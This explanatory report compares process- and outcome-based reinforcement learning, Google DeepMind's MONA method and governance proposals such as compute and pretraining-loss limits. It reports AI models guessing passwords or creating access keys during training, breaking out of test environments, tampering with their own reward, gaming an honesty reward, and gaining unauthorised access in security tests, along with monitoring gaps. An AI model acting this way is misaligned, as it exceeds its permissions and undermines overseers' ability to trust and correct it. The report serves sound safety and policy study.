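Anthropic was giving its opinion of a promising method and did not promise to use it. It also wanted to study the method's limitations and find out when mixtures of process and outcome training become unsafe. It described its research plans in general as short-term bets that it had little attachment to. In the same statement, Anthropic announced that it would soon make public commitments not to develop models beyond certain levels of capability unless they met safety standards, but these commitments didn't concern the training method.

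The company's recent system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, show how far its training has moved. In its description of the training process, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview mentions only "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" meant to fit the model to Claude's constitution, though it later covers reward hacking and the monitoring of behaviour during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes in detail what went wrong during RL.

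Some of that RL had the model operate a computer through its screen. A small fraction of the tasks began at a login page for which the model had no password. Training favoured attempts in which it guessed common passwords, such as "admin123", or in extreme cases created new access keys to get past the page. When Anthropic tested its models on new tasks with the same problem, every production Claude model tried to guess a login every time. Mythos 5.1 went further in about 20% of attempts, hacking the test system in more serious ways.

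This is very close to what the 2023 statement was meant to prevent. A judge who had to approve each step beforehand would probably have objected to guessing a password, but a reward for completing the task did not discourage it. Anthropic then audited all its computer-use environments (practice tasks, each with its own scoring). It found that about half rewarded hacking or made it possible, and removed those from future training until it could improve them.

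#### Quality control instead of a limit

Anthropic has responded to such problems by checking its RL more carefully. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces this effort to Claude Sonnet 3.7, a 2025 model. The company discovered only late in training that the model tended to hack rewards. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than its systems could vet them.

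In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of RL on Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many caveats. Anthropic went back to a version saved before these behaviors appeared and changed the training environments.

In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system that runs them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after fixing them. In the summer, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, it paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

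These measures seem to have reduced how often training rewards cheating. On a large group of coding tasks, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of training episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts to cheat were much more common. On tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, a classifier flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of each model's episodes, with Mythos 5.1 having the lowest rate.

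To see what the checks might be preventing, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted test area, attacked other computer systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the model before this training nor the released models did so to the same degree.

The experiment is good evidence that careful RL is safer than careless RL. It doesn't show whether process-oriented training would have been even safer, because Anthropic didn't train a comparison model that way. Anthropic's monitoring also has gaps. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and staff had tested some computer-use environments only with older models that were too weak to find the hacks.

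### OpenAI

OpenAI still supported process supervision while it was working on the approach that replaced it. On 31 May 2023, the company announced its findings on rewarding models for each step of their reasoning. According to Pachocki, its chief scientist, a project called RLSlow produced the first convincing evidence in mid-2023 that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, which it rewards for results.

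Hunter Lightman, first author on the 2023 paper on process supervision, also appears as a member of the o1 team in *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. By the time of o3, OpenAI described its reasoning models simply as trained to reason through reinforcement learning.

In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI warned that safer methods could be adopted less if they made models less capable, because of "pressure to deploy the most capable model". It hoped process supervision would avoid this problem by also performing better. Process supervision did perform better when a reward model ranked finished maths solutions, but reinforcement learning on results then produced much larger gains.

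OpenAI's view of what was safe also changed, as it came to value unrewarded reasoning as evidence of a model's intentions. Pachocki writes that the company understood this while developing reasoning models. When it released o1-preview in 2024, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid later pressure to make the reasoning look good, and secondarily to stop competitors from training their models on it.

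OpenAI replaced a safety method with a more capable one, but it also had a safety argument for the change, because it thought the new method improved monitoring. Since OpenAI didn't have to give up capability for safety, its choice is weak evidence of what it would do if a safer method made its models clearly worse.

Developers still use both approval and imitation in this training. Pachocki describes two main ways that developers currently try to give models good values. In the first, a judge, usually another AI model, scores actions during RL by whether they fit a written set of principles. This resembles overseer approval, but the model is also rewarded for reaching the goal. In the second, developers draw on what a model has learned from text, for instance by giving it carefully written examples of good behaviour.

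He thinks both have weaknesses. A judge can correct a model only in the kinds of situation that come up in training. In a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went well outside their task. Good habits learned from text can break down under further RL, because a model trained hard towards a difficult goal may learn to reinterpret its principles to permit whatever works. If he is right, adding some approval and imitation to heavy outcome-based RL gives less protection than replacing that RL with them.

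### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has done the most direct research on short horizons, but apparently hasn't applied it to a released model. Neither the MONA paper nor its authors' later comments describe such a use, and the authors advised against using MONA for 2025 systems.

In online comments soon after publication, Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper, explained how the method might work on an agent that uses a computer. In his example, the agent is booking a restaurant table, and the overseer carelessly approves a click on "Menu" when the right link was "Book". The agent's next good move would be to go back, and the overseer could approve that. Shah expected that the agent would be somewhat inefficient and sometimes click the wrong link, but could still do the job.

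A commenter had worried about a version that would use far more compute, in which the agent takes a trillion actions of about 10 tokens each and three AI models spend 10,000 tokens debating every one. Training would then use 1,000 tokens of judging for each token of action. Shah suggested making each step much larger, perhaps 100 such actions, which would cut the ratio to ten to one if the debate stayed the same length. He thought that at this level of capability an ordinary human overseer, or perhaps a single language model, would be enough, which would reduce the overhead further.

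Shah was asked why companies weren't already doing this if it worked. He declined to speculate about his employer, but he didn't think any leading developer was so competent that a method must be useless if the developer didn't use it. The researchers had tried more realistic tasks early in the project and found it very hard to get even ordinary multi-step RL to work on language models. They expected this to have become easier since then, but most of the core team had moved on to other work.

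The lack of adoption partly reflects a lack of testing. Nobody has published a full-scale comparison showing how much performance a real agent would lose if it were trained with MONA. Without one, a company would have to risk an expensive training run on results from small models and two-step tasks.

### Did safety researchers ever hold a line?

In July 2025, the position paper on chain-of-thought monitorability prompted researchers to argue about whether the safety community had once opposed outcome-based RL and then given up. One commenter recalled a consensus, a couple of years earlier, that developers should prefer process-based RL because it rewards actions for reasons people endorse. As evidence, the commenter quoted Anthropic's 2023 statement and the process supervision papers from DeepMind and OpenAI.

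The commenter thought this view had become less popular mainly because outcome-based RL worked better, which made it pointless to recommend an uncompetitive alternative. Outcome-based RL also hadn't yet led to the incomprehensible reasoning that people had feared. It caused a lot of reward hacking, but the hacking was usually visible in the chain of thought as long as nobody trained against it.

Shah disagreed that there had been any meaningful line. He said many people at OpenAI had preferred outcome-based RL for safety reasons, because they wanted to keep training pressure off the chain of thought. He estimated that perhaps five to ten of Google DeepMind's thousands of employees had been keen on process-based RL for safety. He didn't know what had happened inside Anthropic, but would have been surprised if the idea had been central there.

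Another participant remembered it much as Shah did, recalling that some safety researchers had tried to maintain a firm position but most hadn't, and that there had been less agreement about preserving readable reasoning than there was now.

The published record fits Shah's account better. All three documents support process supervision, and Anthropic's goes furthest, but none rules out training on outcomes. The idea also seems to have spread through a small group, and several well-known papers on a method can make its following look larger than it is. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* reports that Karnofsky got the idea mainly from Christiano, and Shah thought he had learned it from Christiano too, either directly or through Jonathan Uesato.

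The dispute also depends on which tasks people have in mind. Shah said he would never have objected to outcome-based RL on short tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems. He cares about long tasks whose results are hard to judge, where MONA would make the most difference. He saw signs that developers would use outcome-based RL on those too, but didn't consider this settled because reasoning models were only about a year old.

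The first commenter concluded from this that developers will probably cross a safety line if doing so brings large gains in capability and no immediate disaster, and that the rule against training on the chain of thought might not last much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI have since broken that rule by accident, but both still treated the breaches as errors in 2026. The prediction hasn't come true so far, though the rule hasn't yet been tested in a case where deliberately breaking it would bring a large and obvious advantage.

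### Smaller organisations

Ought tried to build a product around process supervision. Its research assistant, Elicit, splits a literature review into steps such as finding relevant papers and extracting the same details from each. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Ought's researchers improved programs of this kind by finding the step that had failed and breaking it into smaller ones. This raised accuracy from 25% to 65% on one task, identifying the placebo used in a medical trial. Elicit became an independent company in 2023.

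Elicit relied largely on language models that other companies had trained, so it did not test how to train a frontier model. Its steps control how the program uses a model. If its developer trained the model on outcomes, any bad behavior the model learned carries over to Elicit. Elicit does show that process supervision can have commercial value, since researchers want to check where an answer came from.

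LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025 with about $30 million in donations, proposes a more radical change, a "Scientist AI" with no goals to pursue in the world. One part would form theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Scientist AI could also estimate the chance that an ordinary agent's proposed action would cause harm, so that a program could block the action if the chance was too high.

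The Scientist AI design aims for the consequence-blindness of pretraining but gives up imitation, because a system that copies human text also copies human errors and motives. A Scientist AI is instead supposed to work out why people wrote what they did. LawZero began with a design and a research programme but no model comparable to those of the leading developers. Its starting budget was also small by their standards, so it couldn't soon show whether the approach works at their scale.

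### What developers have committed to

A developer that wanted to keep these features could publish a maximum episode length, cap RL's share of training, or rule out outcome-based reward for certain tasks. We found no public commitment to any such limit. There is none in the training sections of Anthropic's two 2026 system cards, its review of RL for Fable 5.1, its August 2026 account of its safety work, or Pachocki's essay on OpenAI's approach. A company could have an unpublished internal rule, since developers disclose few details of how they train their models.

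The companies' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic tests models against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishes the results. When OpenAI released o3, it assessed the model under its Preparedness Framework in three areas: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic also considers how a model behaves, and after the incidents in security tests it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low instead of very low. But two models with the same abilities and behavior could get the same rating from either company even if one was trained on short episodes and the other on week-long ones.

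Both companies have accepted other restrictions, none of which requires changing what training rewards. Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, because the model's skill at finding security flaws could also help attackers. It had also held a 24-hour alignment review before giving its own staff wide access to an early version. Pachocki writes that OpenAI will hold back further scaling when necessary.

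### Kept for safety, or because they are cheap?

Every leading developer still pretrains its models on existing text, because this provides most of a model's general knowledge more efficiently than RL can. A developer with no interest in safety would do it too. Anthropic offers a better example of imitation kept for safety. To improve its models' conduct, it trains them on stories of well-behaved AI systems and documents about its constitution, though this training supplements RL and doesn't limit it.

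Developers have mixed motives for using overseer approval. They need some way to score essays, advice and other work that no program can check, and using an AI judge takes fewer resources than waiting to see what happens. The same judge can also apply safety principles. Their motives for using short episodes are similarly mixed, since short episodes are quick to run and easy to score.

One way to tell the motives apart is to see what a developer does when the alternative becomes cheaper or more useful. Developers did not keep step-level reward and short episodes as general limits. Once RL on final answers and on long agent tasks began to work well, they expanded both. Leaving the chain of thought ungraded is more likely to have been kept for safety, although it also saves developers the work of judging many pages of reasoning.

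### The market for long tasks

Customers now pay for agents that can work for long periods without help. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two as models for the hardest technical work. In tests before release, they took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. They also completed software migrations for Anthropic's engineers that would otherwise have been infeasible.

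This doesn't prove that Anthropic trained the model on 30-hour episodes, since a model can learn skills in shorter tasks and combine them in a longer one. But success at such work is now a selling point, and training on long tasks is an obvious way to improve it. MONA also needs more judgements for longer tasks, and 30 hours of work at one action a minute could need 1,800.

Price adds to the pressure. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes, less than it charged for the previous version. Suppose each attempt at a job takes a million written tokens. At these prices, a customer would pay $120 for writing if a safer model needed three attempts, compared with $40 for a competing model that needed one.

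Personal agents would bring RL closer to the tasks that worry Shah, where success is hard to define. Pachocki lists a personal AGI for everyone among OpenAI's three main goals. Rewarding such an agent for keeping its user satisfied over months would create the incentive to influence users that Uesato and colleagues described. A developer could instead have an overseer approve each action in advance, but that agent might keep fewer subscribers.

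Developers still put some resources into safety despite competition. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, privacy and reliability work, and its product teams paused most new features. But the teams could return to their usual work once they met fixed goals, and most had done so by early summer. A permanent limit on outcome-based RL, by contrast, would put a company at a disadvantage with every new model for as long as its competitors had no such limit.

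Both companies also argue that staying at the frontier helps them make AI safer. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that too much caution could leave the most safety-conscious researchers working only on systems far behind the frontier. Pachocki writes that OpenAI saw scaling as the only way to stay at the frontier and influence how advanced AI turns out. On this reasoning, a company that accepts much less capable models also loses some of its ability to make AI safer. The argument is much weaker if every competitor has to accept the same reduction in capability.

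## Could a law or an agreement keep these features in place?

A shared rule could make every developer give up the same amount of capability, so that none fell behind the others by accepting it. As of December 2026, none of the main laws and agreements does this for training methods. Their limits, where they have any, are mostly based on how much computing power goes into a model, not on what the developer uses that power for. Inspectors would need access to developers' code and records to enforce a rule about training methods, and even then some breaches would be hard to find.

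### Why one developer or one country is not enough

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the research group's index of AI capability grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The change came in 2024 and roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of RL. A developer that went back to the slower pace would be about a year behind its rivals after two years. A developer that gave up only RL would probably fall less far behind, since other improvements may have contributed to the faster pace.

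Countries face the same problem. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates assume a complete halt, whereas a rule about training methods would slow the countries that signed it rather than stop them, so they would keep their lead for longer.

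A shared rule would have to specify which models it covers, how long an episode may last and which rewards are allowed. Its definition of RL would have to include training a model on its own successful attempts. Somebody would also have to check compliance and decide when to relax the limits.

### A ban on capable long-term planners

Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the law forbid developers from building "sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents, and that governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. The ban would cover agents that pursue any long-term goal, not only those that seek reward. It would presumably leave a pure imitator legal, however large, unless it also worked as a long-term planner.

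Cohen and colleagues expect tests to miss the danger, so a regulator could not wait for an agent to fail one. They propose instead to treat a system as dangerously capable if its developer used enough resources that it might have dangerous abilities. The regulator would not have to prove that it does. Cohen and colleagues don't say how much is enough, and Osogami (2025), who quotes their proposal in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, notes that training compute is the only specific criterion they suggest.

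The controls would probably have to cover pretrained models as well as chips. Suppose one company uses 100 units of compute to pretrain a model, and another can turn that model into a long-term planner with 5 more. A regulator who looked only at the second company's training run would see a small project. Developers would therefore need to report who holds each large pretrained model and what further training they plan before that training starts, because the finished agent would already be illegal.

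It is less clear how such a law should treat MONA, which trains agents to do long tasks without rewarding any action for later results. If the law defined a long-term planner by what the agent can do, it might ban MONA along with ordinary RL. If it defined one by what the training rewards, MONA would be legal and developers would have a strong commercial reason to use it.

### A limit on how long an agent may act alone

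Osogami, a researcher at IBM, would regulate agents by how long they operate without human involvement, however they were trained. He argues that people can find and remove single harmful actions during development, and that a few actions in a row are not much riskier. But nobody can be sure that a sequence of thousands or millions of optimised actions is safe, so he would prohibit such sequences. In the simplest version of his rule, regulators may allow sequences of 100 actions if they know that any sequence of 99 has a very low risk.

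He prefers this to a limit on compute because agents get much of their reasoning ability from computation done while they are in use, which a limit on training compute doesn't count. Usage is also hard to measure, because an agent can save the results of one run and use them in another, and many people can run copies of it in parallel. Running many copies also makes it more likely that one of them finds a harmful loophole. An agent's actions are easy to record.

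A law that limits the number of actions would need to define an action as carefully as MONA has to define a step, because a single action might start a program that performs a million operations. Raising the limit in stages also relies on past good behaviour, but Osogami himself warns that an agent might act harmlessly until some chosen date.

His rule also restricts the use of agents, not their training. A developer could train an agent on week-long episodes and then have a person approve every hundredth action. But the rule would reduce demand for long-horizon training, because under a strict limit nobody could sell an agent for 30 hours of unattended work.

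### Could anyone enforce a ban on RL?

When Christiano and Cohen argued about enforcement in 2023, Christiano thought "no RL" was a poor line to draw because developers could get much the same effect by other means. They could fine-tune a model on its own best attempts, or search for plans that a model rates highly. For example, a developer could train a model by imitation alone to predict how users will rate a business plan, then have a program generate 10,000 plans and choose the one with the highest predicted rating. This involves no RL, but if the predictor overrates some kind of deceptive plan, the search is likely to find one.

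Christiano argued that regulators would have to monitor every use of AI very closely, not just training runs, to prevent all of this. He thought a ban on large models would be far easier to enforce. He also wasn't convinced that a ban on RL would do much to prevent models from deceiving their trainers.

Christiano, by contrast, was fairly optimistic that states could cooperate to enforce such a ban. He was willing to accept that controlling AI might not be much harder than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but he thought states would probably have to do somewhat better than they had with those weapons.

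Christiano is right that a ban on RL would have loopholes, but it could still be useful if they were expensive to use. A company that got around the ban by searching through 10,000 plans would have to pay for the search every time. Large-scale RL would also be hard to hide, because it takes a lot of compute and developers buy practice environments from suppliers whose sales a regulator could inspect.

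Model size has also become a worse measure of capability since 2023. If OpenAI's reasoning models did share a base with GPT-4o, a limit on size would not have prevented most of their gains. Christiano wanted technical research to reduce how much people must give up to comply with a policy. They would give up less under a rule that allowed RL on an overseer's approval, as he preferred, than under a ban on all RL.

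### What an inspector could check

Suppose a developer gave an inspector its training code, its records and enough computing power to rerun parts of the training. Some checks would be fairly simple, but each would leave a gap:

| Feature | Possible check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Change a late reward in a record and see whether an early action gets different credit | Long jobs counted as one step; choosing model versions by their long-term results |
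| RL's share of compute | Compare the developer's accounts with records of chip use | RL on another model whose answers this one copies |
| Source of reward | Change the outcome in a record and see whether the score changes | A judge that learned from earlier outcomes |
| Imitation | Trace where the examples came from and how the developer chose them | Successes of RL-trained agents mixed into other text |

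The horizon is probably the easiest feature to verify, because an inspector can calculate the credit for each action. In the earlier example of an agent that writes tests and then code, the inspector could raise the reward for the code from 0.7 to 1.0. The credit for writing thorough tests would then rise from 0.8 to 1.1 under ordinary RL but stay at 0.1 under MONA. The rule would still need to set a maximum length for a single step, and the inspector would have to ask how the developer chose which version to release.

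RL's share of compute is harder to determine. During RL a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which involves the same calculations as serving customers, so a developer could record some of its RL as ordinary use. It could also move the RL to another model. Suppose it uses 100 units of compute to pretrain a teacher model, 100 on RL for the teacher, 100 to pretrain a student model, and 2 to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. RL is then 0% of the student's own training compute but 33% of the whole project's.

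Even if developers reported their training compute honestly, a cap on RL's share of it might not limit RL much. Under a 10% cap, a developer could use ten times as much RL by also doing ten times as much pretraining. A fixed limit on the amount of RL compute would avoid this, though regulators would have to revise it as methods became more efficient.

The source of reward is the hardest of the three to verify. The inspector can read a short program that runs tests, but many graders are AI models. A grader that never sees the outcome may still have learned to predict it from past outcomes, which would defeat the purpose of overseer approval. The inspector would need to examine the grader's training, and perhaps the training of the model that labelled its examples.

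Random sampling can find common breaches, but only if the sample is drawn from all the training episodes and the inspector recognises the breach. Honest mistakes would be a problem as well as deliberate evasion, as the accidental grading of chains of thought showed.

All these checks would expose trade secrets. A company might let its own government see them, but governments that distrust each other are unlikely to share their training code. They could count each other's chips much more easily, which is one reason international proposals concentrate on compute.

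### What existing rules require

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common way to estimate this number for a language model, described by Osogami, is to multiply the number of weights by the number of training tokens and then by six. By this estimate, training Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, took about 4 × 10²⁵ calculations, so Meta has extra obligations under the Act.

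The Act also requires developers to document how they trained a model, and the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, includes a form for this. A regulator could use this documentation to find out whether a developer relied on long-horizon RL. The code also asks developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. But neither the Act nor the code sets a maximum horizon, limits RL's share of training or rules out rewarding results.

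Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers in the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and China largely assumed that more pretraining was how AI would become more capable. Developers were already turning to other methods, such as having models reason for longer.

In September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on what the administration calls "Super Intelligence". The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). These commitments don't concern training methods, and the accord isn't legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open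 Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving the companies to police themselves.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, goes much further. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ calculations, which is less than DeepSeek-R1 used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 of 2025's leading AI chips, worth about $500,000, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would track new chips and carry out inspections. To protect the limits, it would also restrict research into better training algorithms.

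The research restrictions could slow the development of new RL methods, but the compute limit applies equally to imitation and RL. It might even favour RL, because a developer with a fixed amount of compute would look for the mix of methods that produced the most capable model. The first RL after pretraining has brought large gains for little compute, so that mix would probably include a good deal of RL.

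A law could instead require a property of the finished model, such as reasoning that people can monitor. After a summer in which AI agents from several developers broke into outside computer systems, O'Keefe and Winter argued in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that capability must not advance at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. Such a law would leave developers free to choose their training methods, and an inspector could test the model without reading its training code. But the law's effectiveness would depend on the quality of the tests, and developers might train models to pass them.

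### Pacing by pretraining loss

In September 2026, Pachocki called for shared safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Two months later, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggested perplexity as a basis for them. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two rise and fall together. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross a limit only after reaching some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

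OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of data from its own code. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra and Denain (2026), the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December with his company's own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but pointed out that loss does not depend on RL. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives the figures behind his objection:

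| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Likewise, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have done little to slow OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

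A limit on pretraining alone would also give developers more reason to expand RL, because they could no longer make a model more capable by improving its pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights this as one of Anthropic's two main concerns, since RL has its own alignment problems. The other concern is that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

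Pachocki acknowledged that loss doesn't measure progress made after pretraining, and his proposal allows for other measurements. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think RL and other later training may already be enough to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could then help build more capable AI despite the limit. They still support a limit on loss as a first step, since it would slow progress somewhat and developers could add further limits later.

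Developers could also cheat. Perplexity depends on the probability a model gives to each token that actually comes next, and it is infinite if any of those probabilities is zero. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, so it would satisfy any limit. An auditor would easily notice that trick, but detecting subtler versions might require reading the training code and data, or training the model a little further to see what it can really do.

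A limit on loss would have mixed effects on the proposals to keep imitation. Wang and colleagues found that better pretraining helps models solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so a limit could help keep models' reasoning readable. But it would restrict pretraining, which is mostly imitation, while allowing long-horizon RL to grow. To prevent that growth, developers would have to accept a limit on RL as well, which again raises the problem of how to verify it.

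Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data on these measures with OpenAI and others. Limits based on such measures would count gains from RL, so they would not push developers towards RL in the same way. But they would allow any training method that stayed within them, so developers would keep short horizons, imitation or process supervision only if those methods helped them meet the limits.
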